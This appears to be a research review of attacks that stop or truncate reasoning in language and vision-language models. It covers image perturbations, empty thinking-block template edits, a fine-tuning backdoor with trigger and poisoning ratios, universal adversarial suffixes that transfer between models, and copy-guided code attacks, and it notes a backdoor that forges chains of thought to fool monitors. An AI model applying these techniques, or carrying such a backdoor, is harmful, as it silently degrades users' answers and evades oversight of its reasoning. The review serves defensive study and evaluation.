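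On A-OKVQA, LLaVA kept 92.21 percent of its correct answers when the prompt did not ask for a rationale and the image was not attacked. It therefore lost about 8 points without the rationale, compared with 88 under the stop-reasoning attack. MiniGPT4-7B kept 61.38 percent without the rationale, a loss of about 39 points, compared with 97 under the attack. If suppressing the rationale with an image does about as much harm as leaving it out of the prompt, the remaining damage comes from the attack's push away from the correct answer letter.

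Suppression still matters, mainly because it made the attacker's push towards a wrong answer more effective in this experiment. LLaVA lost 64 points from that push when it had its rationale, and 8 points from leaving out the rationale alone. Those losses add up to 72 points, but the model lost 99 when it faced the push without a rationale.

Wang and colleagues never tested an image optimized only to suppress the rationale. Their loss always includes L_answer, which also targets the answer letter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stopping the reasoning. The accuracy without a rationale is only a stand-in for that test, because it was measured with an unaltered image and a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning.

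Testing only the questions that a model answers correctly with a rationale also exaggerates how much the rationale helps. A model that guesses among four choices on 1,000 questions would get about 250 right with a rationale. Asked those 250 again without one, it would get about 63 right. Its accuracy would seem to fall from 100 to 25 percent, although the rationale never helped. OpenFlamingo's 34.80 percent on A-OKVQA, where each question has four choices, is not far above that 25 percent. The selection also leaves out every question that a model gets wrong with a rationale and right without one, so removing the rationale can never raise the measured accuracy.

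### What suppression alone costs newer models

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They tested five models that read images and reason in a marked block, all trained from the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. They suppressed the reasoning with text, by adding a closed reasoning block that contained only an uninformative remark. They left the images unchanged, did nothing to push the models towards a wrong answer, and measured accuracy on whole benchmarks instead of on questions chosen for their correct answers.

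Accuracy hardly changed. Across five benchmarks of spatial questions, such as where one object stands in relation to another, accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 comparisons, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 2.25 points. The largest gain was 6.15 points, from 54.37 to 60.52 percent, for a model called SpaceR on multi-step questions, where one might expect reasoning to help most. The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 61.17 percent on those questions, higher than any of the five reasoning models did with their reasoning switched on.

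(The paper's text names two other models, Video-R1 and Vision-R1, as the ones that changed most. Its own table shows the largest changes for SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, and the latter improved on all five benchmarks.)

The models did become less certain. Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of the answer tokens, which is low when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Entropy rose for every model on all four benchmarks for which they give figures. For Video-R1 on questions about objects, it rose from 0.12 to 4.62. This could help an attacker who alters the picture, because when the right answer leads by less, a smaller change in the logits can put another answer ahead. That would fit the LLaVA results, where suppressing reasoning and pushing on the answer letter reinforced each other. But Zhao and colleagues did not alter any pictures, so the connection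 is a guess.

Other visual tasks depend much more on reasoning. *VisRes Bench* (2025), a test of visual reasoning at three levels of difficulty, compares models with thinking mode on and off. Thinking helped every model at every level, and it helped most at the middle level, which requires reasoning about a single attribute. Without thinking, open models scored about 25 percent, close to random guessing. An image that only suppressed reasoning could therefore remove almost all of a model's ability on one task without affecting its performance on another.

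### Image attacks since 2024

No one appears to have published a replication of the stop-reasoning attack on a multimodal reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, or a successor that uses an image to close a marked reasoning block early. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey of multimodal reasoning, describes research on attacks against such models as in its early stages. Most related work studies attacks that either control what a model writes or corrupt its reasoning.

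The attack most similar to the stop term forces a refusal. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) describes altering images so that a model answers harmless questions with a set sentence of apology. The tests used 161 pairs of images and questions that the models normally answer. With a perturbation budget of 4, a quarter of what Wang and colleagues allowed, the attack succeeded at least 88.20 percent of the time on each of four models. With larger budgets, the lowest rate was 94.41 percent.

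The result suggests that an image can determine the opening words of an output without separately pushing the model toward an answer letter, and the stop term has to do much the same. Causing a refusal may be easier, though, because developers already train models to refuse some requests, whereas opening with an answer and no rationale goes against an explicit instruction in the prompt.

Other attackers let the model reason but make it reason wrongly. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) considers a backdoor in which a trigger in the image makes the model write a chain of thought leading to an answer the attacker chose. The chain is meant to convince users and any software that monitors it. Suppressing the reasoning can't do this, because a missing rationale is easy to notice when the prompt asked for one. In robotics, *Reasoning as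 a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cites an attack that hijacks a robot model's chain of thought with an adversarial patch, a visible pattern placed in front of the camera.

Some models reason by passing internal lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing text, which researchers call latent reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one case where a barely visible change to an image led such a model to a wrong answer. The model's internal operations for zooming in and highlighting failed to recover the relevant evidence, but its reasoning did not stop.

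An image attack on a current reasoning model could target just the end-of-thinking token, in the first position of the reasoning block, so it would not need the template that Wang and colleagues used. One token is a shorter target than a whole answer sentence, and the experiments on speech models show that a sound can make a single special token the most probable first choice. An image might do the same, but a model that has learned to write hundreds of tokens of reasoning may give the end-of-thinking token a very low probability at the start. If the attack did not also try to change the answer, it would show how much suppressing reasoning with an image harms the model's answers, which has not been measured.

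## Why does it matter that the deciding evidence comes last?

In the pens example, a model that stopped reasoning before it reached the second free pen answered 27 euros instead of 24. The second free pen is *late-stated evidence*, information that determines the answer but appears only near the end of the chain.

The argument that late evidence makes a model more vulnerable has three premises:

1. The model bases its answer on the text it has written so far.
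2. The deciding fact may appear late in that text.
3. Every token before the deciding fact gives the model another chance to stop.

If all three are true, an attack that raises the stop probability throughout the reasoning does the most harm to long chains whose deciding fact comes last.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack gives the stop token a probability of 0.005 at every step. The question has four options. The model answers correctly once it has written the deciding fact, and guesses at random if it stops before then. If the fact is complete at token n, the model gets that far with probability 0.995ⁿ, so

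expected accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.995ⁿ

| Deciding fact complete at token | Chance of getting that far | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 86% |
| 200 | 37% | 53% |
| 600 | 5% | 29% |

When the deciding fact appears at token 600, the model does barely better than guessing, even though its chance of stopping at any one token is only one in 200.

The formula depends on how many tokens come before the fact, not on the fact's relative position in the chain. A 2,000-token chain that states the fact at token 40 does exactly as well as a 40-token chain that ends with it, so a fact in the last sentence of a short chain is fairly safe.

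### What happens without the assumptions

The example assumes a constant probability of stopping. Suppose instead that the model can stop only before each new 20-token sentence, with a probability of 9.5 percent each time. All three accuracies stay the same, because they depend only on the total probability of stopping before the model reaches the fact.

That total depends on how long the attack lasts. If it raises the stop probability for the first 40 tokens and then wears off, the model scores 86 percent whether the fact comes at token 40, 200 or 600. An attack that acts only on the first token also does the same harm wherever the fact appears. The argument therefore applies to truncation but not to suppression, which is the main effect of the image attack by Wang and colleagues.

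The example also assumes that the model samples its tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always stops at the same place for a given input, so for each question it either always reaches the fact or never does. Longer chains still have more places where the stop token might become the most likely token, but accuracy need not fall smoothly as chains get longer.

Finally, the example assumes the model has no partial knowledge. If its chance of answering correctly instead rises evenly from 25 percent at the start to 100 percent at the deciding fact, expected accuracy is 93, 72 and 49 percent for the three positions. Unfinished reasoning can also mislead the model, as in the pens example. If it always picks a tempting wrong option until it reaches the fact, expected accuracy falls to 82, 37 and 5 percent. If the model can already answer 90 percent of such questions without reasoning, accuracy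 never drops below 90 percent.

All these cases fit one formula. Let A(t) be the model's accuracy when it answers after t tokens of reasoning. Then

expected accuracy = Σₜ P(reasoning ends after t tokens) × A(t)

The attack determines the probabilities, while A(t) depends on the model and the question. Researchers have measured A(t) by cutting off chains of thought at different points and asking the model for its answer.

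### Accuracy after a cut

The method is older than reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought influences the answer at all. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, and counted how often the answer matched the one given with the whole chain. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

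The chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. On AQuA, the model rarely gave its final answer before the last two steps.

An attack that changes a model's answers doesn't always make them less accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service examination, ranked second to AQuA in how much the answer depended on the chain of thought. But reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point on LogiQA, compared with 15 on AQuA. An attacker who removed the reasoning on LogiQA would change many answers but hardly lower the score.

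The layout of the reasoning matters too. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same test to ordinary chains and to *factored decomposition*, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones and answers them separately. The model often reached its final answer early in ordinary chains, but with factored decomposition it needed more of the reasoning before it gave that answer consistently. Cutting factored reasoning at the same point should therefore change more answers.

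Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off open reasoning models at points from 10 to 90 percent of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy generally rose with the share of the reasoning that the model kept, with exceptions such as Magistral, a model that sometimes scored slightly higher with a late cut than with none. (The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 60 percent, comes from a different test, in which new information about the problem arrives late in the reasoning.) After an early cut, the models often went on reasoning inside the answer, much as Koh and colleagues found after inserted markers, so these results may understate how much accuracy would fall if the rest of the reasoning were lost altogether.

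The broadest recent figures come from *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 15,000 reasoning chains from seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, then had two other models answer from shortened versions of the chains. Jev only chooses among options and writes no text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was tested both choosing an option and writing a short answer. Each accuracy in the table is the model's accuracy without any reasoning plus the gain they report.

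| Share of the chain before the cut | Jev | Luna, choosing an option | Luna, writing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| 10% | 69.2% | 59.5% | 59.3% |
| 50% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| 100% | 75.9% | 75.8% | 75.6% |

In these averages, the first half of the chain added more accuracy than the second half for both models, and the first tenth added the most for its length. The models saw only the last 1,000 or so tokens before each cut, so the averages may understate how much the earlier text helped.

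The pattern differed between subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first tenth of the chain lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.4 points, while the end of the complete chain raised it by 10.9. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions, the first tenth alone raised it by 8.6 points. Average accuracy can also rise gradually even when each answer changes suddenly, if each chain has one deciding step and these steps fall at different points.

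Wang, Xue and colleagues also had the reasoning models answer from their own unfinished chains, after a fixed number of tokens. Accuracy was 53.4 percent with no reasoning, 65.5 percent with up to 500 tokens, 71.7 percent with up to 1,500 and 76.9 percent with no limit. A limit of 1,500 tokens cost 15.4 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1 point on MedQA, an easier medical set. (Chains that ended within the limit kept their normal answer, so part of this difference may come from how many chains the limit affected.)

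Missing evidence may not explain the whole loss. On chains that the 1,500-token limit cut, Jev scored about 8 points higher than the reasoning models when both read the same last 1,000 tokens. Jev is a different model with its own knowledge, but the gap suggests some of the loss comes from how a model answers after a cut.

### When does the answer settle?

A truncation curve shows how often the answer is right after a cut. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured when the answer stops changing. They added one sentence of reasoning at a time, asked for an answer after each, and found the earliest point from which the answer stayed the same to the end. If that point is the seventh sentence of ten, the *answer convergence ratio* is 0.7.

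They also tried to save computation by raising the logit of the end-of-thinking token during generation. An attacker tries to raise that logit through the input, so this is the closest available test of the late-evidence argument. The table gives their results for R1-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights.

| Questions | Most common convergence ratio | Normal length in tokens | Change in length with the raised logit | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, raised logit |
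|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | near 0 | 523 | −18% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 0.8 | 236 | −6% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | about 0.8 | 1,959 | −51% | 91.0% | 68.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | near 0.9 | 3,279 | −53% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | near 0.9 | 8,472 | −71% | 73.3% | 43.3% |

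On factual questions, where the answer usually settled at once, accuracy rose slightly. On AIME 2024, where it settled late in very long chains, accuracy fell by 30 points. Answers on GSM8K and MATH-500 most often settled at about the same relative point in the chain, but a typical MATH-500 chain was about eight times as long, and accuracy fell by 23 points on MATH-500 compared with about 2 on GSM8K. This fits the worked example, where the number of tokens before the deciding fact determines the risk.

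Difficulty is another possible explanation, since a model is less likely to guess the answer to a harder problem. Raising the logit also removed more reasoning on some sets than on others. The effect depends on the model too. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the same method barely shortened the output and lowered the score by at most 7 points on any of the five sets.

Liu and Wang interpret their convergence results as evidence of waste, because on mathematics the answer typically settled after about 60 percent of the reasoning steps, and an operator can save the rest. But if an attacker stops the model before that point, it may give a different answer from the one it would have settled on.

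An answer can also look settled when it isn't. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) repeatedly asked two reasoning models for their current answers while they worked through mathematics problems. Among the chains where consecutive answers agreed at some point, half reached their first agreement within the first tenth of the chain. The first agreed answer was correct only 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for the completed chains. On one problem, a model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46.

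These early answers may be little more than placeholders that the model gives because it was asked for an answer. Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two different wordings at the same point in a chain of reasoning. The two wordings produced different answers 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the chain, but only 16 percent of the time in the final third.

One of their stopping rules waited until the last 12 answers agreed, but 216 of its stops still gave an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these cases, the model would have changed a wrong answer to a correct one. In 16 it would have done the reverse, and in the other 45 both answers were wrong. This suggests that the late part of a mathematical chain often contains corrections, which a truncation attack would prevent.

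### What the model may already know

Some researchers look for the answer inside the model instead of asking for it. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the answer from the numbers the model computes as it reads or writes.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes such a test on a model that chooses actions and sometimes abstains. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than the text alone allowed, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the end, the score rose to 0.976. The low early scores are more informative than the high final one. By the end, the probe may be picking up a decision that the model has just written out, so the final score is weak evidence about the earlier reasoning.

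*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe identified the final letter 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for always guessing the most common letter. At the end of the reasoning, the probe was right 91.5 percent of the time. One of the experiment's planned controls failed, so the paper treats these numbers only as background.

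On arithmetic problems, cutting a model's reasoning short could do more harm than suppressing it entirely. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes models that often answered correctly straight from the question, did worse partway through their reasoning, and settled on a stable answer only near the end.

Other experiments, however, suggest that a model often settles on its answer early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-4B, after each sentence and recorded its answer. Averaged over four kinds of task, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases. The model wrote about 760 more tokens after its last change. When the task was to choose a software tool, the answer almost never changed.

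Truncation can't alter an answer that is the same at every point in the chain. The 32 percent figure implies that it could affect at most about a third of these answers, some for the better, but this may understate the effect because the researchers filter out brief changes of answer as noise. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, these changes occurred about three times per chain, and an attack that stopped the model during one would still produce a different answer.

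Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that a probe could sometimes predict whether a model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The chain of thought often justified the new decision.

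These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. The request alone may be enough for a model to determine whether it needs a search tool, but the model has to work through a competition problem to get the answer. The premise that the deciding fact comes late holds best for problems that require a long calculation.

### Altered endings

The end of a reasoning chain can also sway the answer when the chain is complete. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the results at the ends of calculation steps, leaving the steps themselves intact. They then gave five reasoning models the original problem and the altered text, presented as each model's own previous thinking.

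The models often adopted the false result, even on problems they had solved correctly on their own. Cui and colleagues score this from 0.5, when a model keeps the right digit, to 1, when it adopts the altered one. In a test of only six word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.5. In plain arithmetic, the models were generally less likely to adopt the false result when more digits were wrong, perhaps because a larger error is easier to detect.

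Cui and colleagues also changed the structure of the altered reasoning by deleting passages where the model reflects on its work, deleting passages where it checks its result, or inserting irrelevant steps. On addition problems, each change made the models less likely to adopt the false result. The researchers conclude that the final tokens of a step affect the answer more than the structure around them. But they changed the structure only of reasoning that already contained a false result, so the experiment doesn't show how much those changes would harm correct reasoning.

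A model may therefore give great weight to a stated result, which is not the same as deciding evidence. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated the two using 300 school mathematics problems with written solutions. When the solution ended with a line that gave the answer, errors in its last third lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points. Without that line, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

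When only that line was removed, the model still answered 96 percent of the problems correctly from the remaining text. A cut just before the answer line should therefore barely reduce accuracy, because the model has already finished its calculations. To do damage, an attacker has to stop the model before it completes the last calculation it needs.

In another set of 60 problems, Garcia used solutions that gave the important quantities at the start and did not restate the answer at the end. Errors in the first third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also found early errors more harmful. An inserted error carried through to the answer 33.5 percent of the time when it came early in the chain and 22.5 percent when it came late, though differences in task difficulty explain part of that gap.

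Such results don't necessarily contradict the late-evidence argument, because corrupting a step and cutting a chain are different interventions. An early error can spread through everything the model writes afterwards, while a cut leaves the early steps intact and removes only what follows. If the first steps decide the answer, an attacker who stops the chain halfway does little damage, even though tampering with its beginning would do a lot.

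### An untested link

No published attack study appears to have varied the position of the deciding evidence. In their key-change analysis, Wang and colleagues sorted changes to rationales by whether they affected important words, not by where those words appeared. Cui and colleagues altered results without shortening the reasoning. Liu and Wang made models stop early, but their question sets differ in difficulty and length as well as in when the answer is settled. The claim that attacks do the most damage when the deciding evidence comes late is therefore inferred from truncation experiments. The inference is reasonably strong for hard mathematics and weak for tasks where the model's answer is settled at the outset.

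An experimenter could test this directly by giving a model ten short documents, only one of which settles the question, and asking it to discuss them in order. Moving that document from first to last would change when the deciding fact appears while keeping the length of the reasoning about the same. Accuracy should fall as the document moves back if the attack raises the probability of stopping throughout the reasoning, but the document's position should make no difference if the attack affects only the first token.

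## How are thinking markers used to switch reasoning off?

A reasoning model that receives an empty reasoning block usually answers immediately. Zhu and colleagues call this the *unthinking vulnerability*. They expected it because of an older method for getting past a model's refusals, in which the attacker makes the output begin with a phrase of agreement. The model is then more likely to comply, because models tend to continue in line with their first tokens. Likewise, if the text already contains both thinking markers with nothing between them, the model will most likely answer next.

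In one example, a model is asked to count the letter r in "strawberry". It normally writes more than 300 tokens and correctly answers three. After an empty thinking block, it writes just over ten tokens and answers two.

To test how widespread the weakness is, researchers edited the chat templates of seven open models to place an empty reasoning block directly before the output. They then ran the models on the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024. Four models skipped their reasoning every time, two did so 93.3 percent of the time, and one did so 90 percent of the time. Output length and accuracy both fell by 63 to 97 percent, depending on the model. These experiments count an attack as successful if the reasoning block contains no text, whether or not the answer is correct.

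A week after releasing its R1 models, DeepSeek changed the models' template so that the input ends with the opening marker, which makes the model start to reason. But on the smallest R1 model, adding only the closing marker still suppressed reasoning on 98.7 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 99.2 percent for the empty block under the old template.

Operators can use the weakness too. Zhu and colleagues built Monitoring of Thought, a tool that inserts the closing marker to save computation. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) describes how an operator can use Qwen3's official off switch to suppress the reasoning for a single prompt.

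An attacker who cannot edit the template has to get the model to write the empty block itself. Asking it to do so rarely works. When Zhu and colleagues told two DeepSeek models to skip their thinking and start with an empty block, the models did so 2.5 and 3.4 percent of the time. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt, half of them without reasoning, never worked. The researchers therefore developed two stronger attacks, which they call *Breaking of Thought*. One plants a backdoor during training, and the other searches for a suffix to add to the question.

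### Teaching a model to skip its reasoning

The backdoor relies on *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The attacker mixes normal examples with poisoned ones, which pair the trigger with an empty thinking block. Fine-tuning makes each example's output more likely given its input. The trigger is the only consistent difference between the two kinds of input, so the model learns to make the end-of-thinking token likely at the start of the block when the trigger is present and unlikely otherwise. In a talk on this work, *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu (2025) describes the result as a shortcut from the trigger to the empty block.

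Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 400 examples, of which 160 were poisoned and the rest were normal. The trigger was a short, ordinary question placed after the user's own. Fine-tuning changed only a small part of the model. On one consumer graphics card, it took five minutes for a model with 1.5 billion weights and nine minutes for one with 7 billion.

With the trigger present, the eight models tested skipped their reasoning on 97.6 to 100 percent of MATH-500 problems and 90 to 100 percent of AIME problems. Without it, they wrote out their reasoning at least 96 percent of the time, so someone who tried such a model would probably notice nothing odd.

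That last figure would not show whether the answers got worse, which can happen even when the reasoning looks normal. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that covered only the backdoor, compared accuracy before and after the fine-tuning, with no trigger in the input. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy barely changed on three sets of mathematics problems, but the accuracy of QwQ, a model with 32 billion weights, fell from 50 to 33.3 percent on AIME. The drop is only five problems, but a careful buyer who reran the benchmark might notice it.

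An attacker may need fewer poisoned examples if the trigger is a string of random tokens instead of an ordinary question. With the question as the trigger, the success rate on the smallest model dropped below 80 percent once the poisoning ratio was under 0.2. With random tokens, a ratio of 0.1, or 40 examples, was enough for 100 percent success on both models that Zhu and colleagues tried. However, a user is more likely to notice random tokens.

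They also tried *direct preference optimization*, a training method that shows the model a better and a worse output for each input. For inputs with the trigger, they marked the output without reasoning as the better one. Every model then skipped its reasoning on every triggered problem in both sets. This method also generally lowered accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning did. On MATH-500, the smallest model lost 57 percent of its normal accuracy, compared with 22 percent.

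*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, classes this attack as process manipulation, because it removes the reasoning instead of corrupting its content. The survey notes that defences which search the reasoning for faulty or harmful logic don't work against this attack, because there is no text to examine.

### Searching for a suffix

The second attack leaves the model's weights alone. The attacker adds a string of tokens, s, to the question x and looks for the string that minimises

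L(s) = −log P(opening marker, closing marker | x + s)

By the rules of probability, this splits into two terms:

L(s) = −log P(opening marker | x + s) − log P(closing marker | x + s, opening marker)

A reasoning model nearly always opens its thinking block, so the first term starts close to zero. The search therefore works almost entirely on reducing the second term, which is the stop-token objective applied to the first position in the block. Under DeepSeek's newer template, only the second term remains. The attack still succeeded every time on the smallest model, but took about 10 search steps instead of 8.

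Zhu and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient search, with at most 512 steps, to find a 10-token suffix. Once the loss fell below 0.5, a probability of about 61 percent for the pair of markers, the program checked every fifth step whether the model's output began with an empty thinking block. Shorter suffixes were harder to find. With three tokens, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of problems and needed nearly 100 steps on the smallest model.

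The first test used a separate suffix for each problem. In the second, the researchers looked for a single suffix that would work on any problem. They began with one MATH-500 problem and added another whenever the suffix worked on all the current ones, until they had ten. They then tried the suffix on the other 490 problems and on AIME. The table gives the results for the four DeepSeek-R1 models.

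| Model size (weights) | Search steps, one suffix per problem | Success on MATH-500, one suffix per problem | Success on 490 unseen problems, shared suffix | Success on AIME, shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 100% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| 7 billion | 34 | 97.0% | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| 14 billion | 55 | 99.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| 32 billion | 170 | 94.2% | 91.6% | 83.3% |

Zhu and colleagues take the growing number of steps as a sign that more capable models are harder to attack. That holds within the DeepSeek family but not beyond it. QwQ is as large as the biggest DeepSeek model in the table and scores higher on AIME, yet the attack needed only 20 steps and never failed on it. On Marco-o1, which has only 7 billion weights, the attack needed 153 steps.

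The shared suffix is the more worrying result because an attacker can use it without knowing the question in advance. However, the experiments put the suffix directly after the question, so they don't show how well it would work in the middle of a long retrieved document.

For the black-box case, the researchers optimised suffixes on two DeepSeek models and tried them on a third, the target. They started with the model that was easier to attack, then added the harder one and gave more weight to whichever had the higher loss. They also kept a ranked list of candidate suffixes to try on the target.

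Suffixes from the 7- and 14-billion-weight models suppressed reasoning in the 32-billion-weight model on 83 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Suffixes from the two smallest models did so on 75 percent. Across the four combinations of models tested, the success rate on AIME ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

These suffixes transferred far better than the sounds that silence Whisper, most of which failed on models of other sizes. This may be partly because the researchers chose source models with architecture and tokenization similar to the target's. All four models belong to one family, so the results don't show whether a suffix would work on a model from another developer.

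### Why harder problems lose more

Both attacks lowered accuracy more on AIME than on MATH-500. With the backdoor, DeepSeek-R1-7B lost about 28 percent of its normal accuracy on MATH-500 and 71 percent on AIME. The next table shows the resulting accuracies, calculated from the normal scores that Zhu and colleagues report, and the average length of the triggered outputs.

| Model | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, with trigger | AIME, normal | AIME, with trigger | Tokens with trigger, MATH-500 |
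|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 84.6% | 65.6% | 31.8% | 6.7% | 690 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.0% | 67.4% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 389 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 95.0% | 62.8% | 66.5% | 6.7% | 395 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96.6% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 17.0% | 391 |
| Light-R1-7B | 91.6% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 13.3% | 357 |
| Open-R1-7B | 90.2% | 69.8% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 441 |
| QwQ | 95.2% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 13.3% | 368 |
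| Marco-o1 | 72.0% | 16.8% | 23.3% | 6.7% | 28 |

Seven of the eight models also lost more percentage points on AIME than on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, lost 40 points on AIME and 26 on MATH-500. Low starting scores, which make any loss look larger in relative terms, therefore don't explain the gap. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and small differences between models' AIME results mean little.

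The last column suggests an explanation. Seven of the models still wrote several hundred tokens per MATH-500 problem, which is enough for a short worked solution. The examples of the suffix attack include such solutions, written step by step after the empty block. A short solution may be all the model needs on many MATH-500 problems, but it can't replace the roughly 12,000 tokens that DeepSeek-R1-7B normally writes on AIME.

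Marco-o1 is an exception, but its results support this account. Its triggered answers on MATH-500 averaged 28 tokens, which leaves almost no room for working, and it lost 77 percent of its accuracy there, slightly more than on AIME. The cause is probably the fine-tuning data. Zhu and colleagues took Marco-o1's examples from a different dataset than the other models', and a model fine-tuned on poisoned examples that omit the working will tend to omit it too.

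The earlier version of the paper used that dataset for every model. In that version, DeepSeek-R1-7B's triggered answers averaged 18 tokens on a mixed set of test questions, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 25 percent, compared with 67 percent in the table. The two versions also differ in the number of poisoned examples and in other training settings, so answer length may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

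When the answers are this short, accuracy no longer falls more on harder problems. In the earlier version, Zhu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-7B on grade-school problems, where the trigger cut accuracy from 94 to 15.2 percent, the largest loss on any of their four benchmarks in both points and relative terms. On the harder AIME problems, accuracy fell from 53.3 to 16.7 percent. A model that has to answer immediately cannot write down even the few steps a grade-school problem takes.

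The same paper nevertheless reports that losses grow with difficulty. It sorts mathematics problems into four levels and, for the same model and kind of backdoor, gives a relative loss of 3.2 percent on basic problems and 82.7 percent on expert ones. The small loss on basic problems is hard to reconcile with the 84 percent loss of accuracy on grade-school problems. The comparison between MATH-500 and AIME in the later version is better evidence, because the pattern holds for almost every model and for both attacks.

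*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a finding that, on many easier reasoning problems, a probe can read the final answer from the model's internal activations at the first few tokens of its reasoning. Some of these problems may need no written steps, so suppressing the reasoning on them should do little harm.

Reasoning may also not help with some weaknesses, however hard the task. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models weigh claims from different sources. Specious numbers influenced them about as much as a plausible method did, whether thinking was on or off. Switching thinking on or off would therefore not change how easily an attacker could mislead these models with such numbers.

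Breaking of Thought removes the whole chain of reasoning, so the gap between MATH-500 and AIME shows how much written work a problem requires and doesn't confirm the argument about evidence stated late. Testing that argument would require an attack that lets the model start reasoning and stops it partway.

### Stop tokens that follow copied text

In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a *copy-guided attack* that could make a model stop reasoning early. In their scenario, a programmer asks a reasoning model to check or summarise code from a public repository, and the attacker controls the code but not the request. While it reasons, the model often repeats names from the code, such as the name of a function it is about to discuss. The most recent tokens strongly influence the next one, so a carefully chosen name might make a stop token likely each time the model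 writes it.

The attacker's string t, used as a function name, appears twice in the text that the model continues, once in the code and once in the reasoning. The loss is

−log P(target | request, code containing t, reasoning so far, t)

Li and colleagues chose five target outputs: the end-of-thinking token, which would truncate the reasoning; the EOS token, which would interrupt the output; an endless repetition; a refusal; and a false statement that the code is unsafe. The attacker can't know the exact request or what the model will write before it reaches the name, so a practical string has to work for many requests and many ways the reasoning might begin.

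They tried to find such strings for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights and one harmless program of 35 lines, using an extended form of greedy coordinate gradient search. They simplified the problem in stages:

1. In the easiest version, the name in the code stayed fixed and only its copy in the reasoning changed. All five targets worked.
2. Next, the string had to be the same in both places, for one request and one opening. The repetition, the refusal and the false statement worked, after about six hours of computation each. Neither stop token did.
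3. For one request and 25 openings, they estimated that the search would take 80 days.
4. For 25 requests and 25 openings, which make 625 combinations, the estimate was more than 8,000 days.

So they never produced a function name that stops the reasoning when the model copies it from the code. The attack succeeded in the easiest version, but this shows only that a suitable string placed directly in the reasoning can make the model produce either stop token next. An attacker who controls only the code cannot place a string there directly. The paper's abstract claims more than these results show, because it lists premature termination among the effects that the attack reliably causes.

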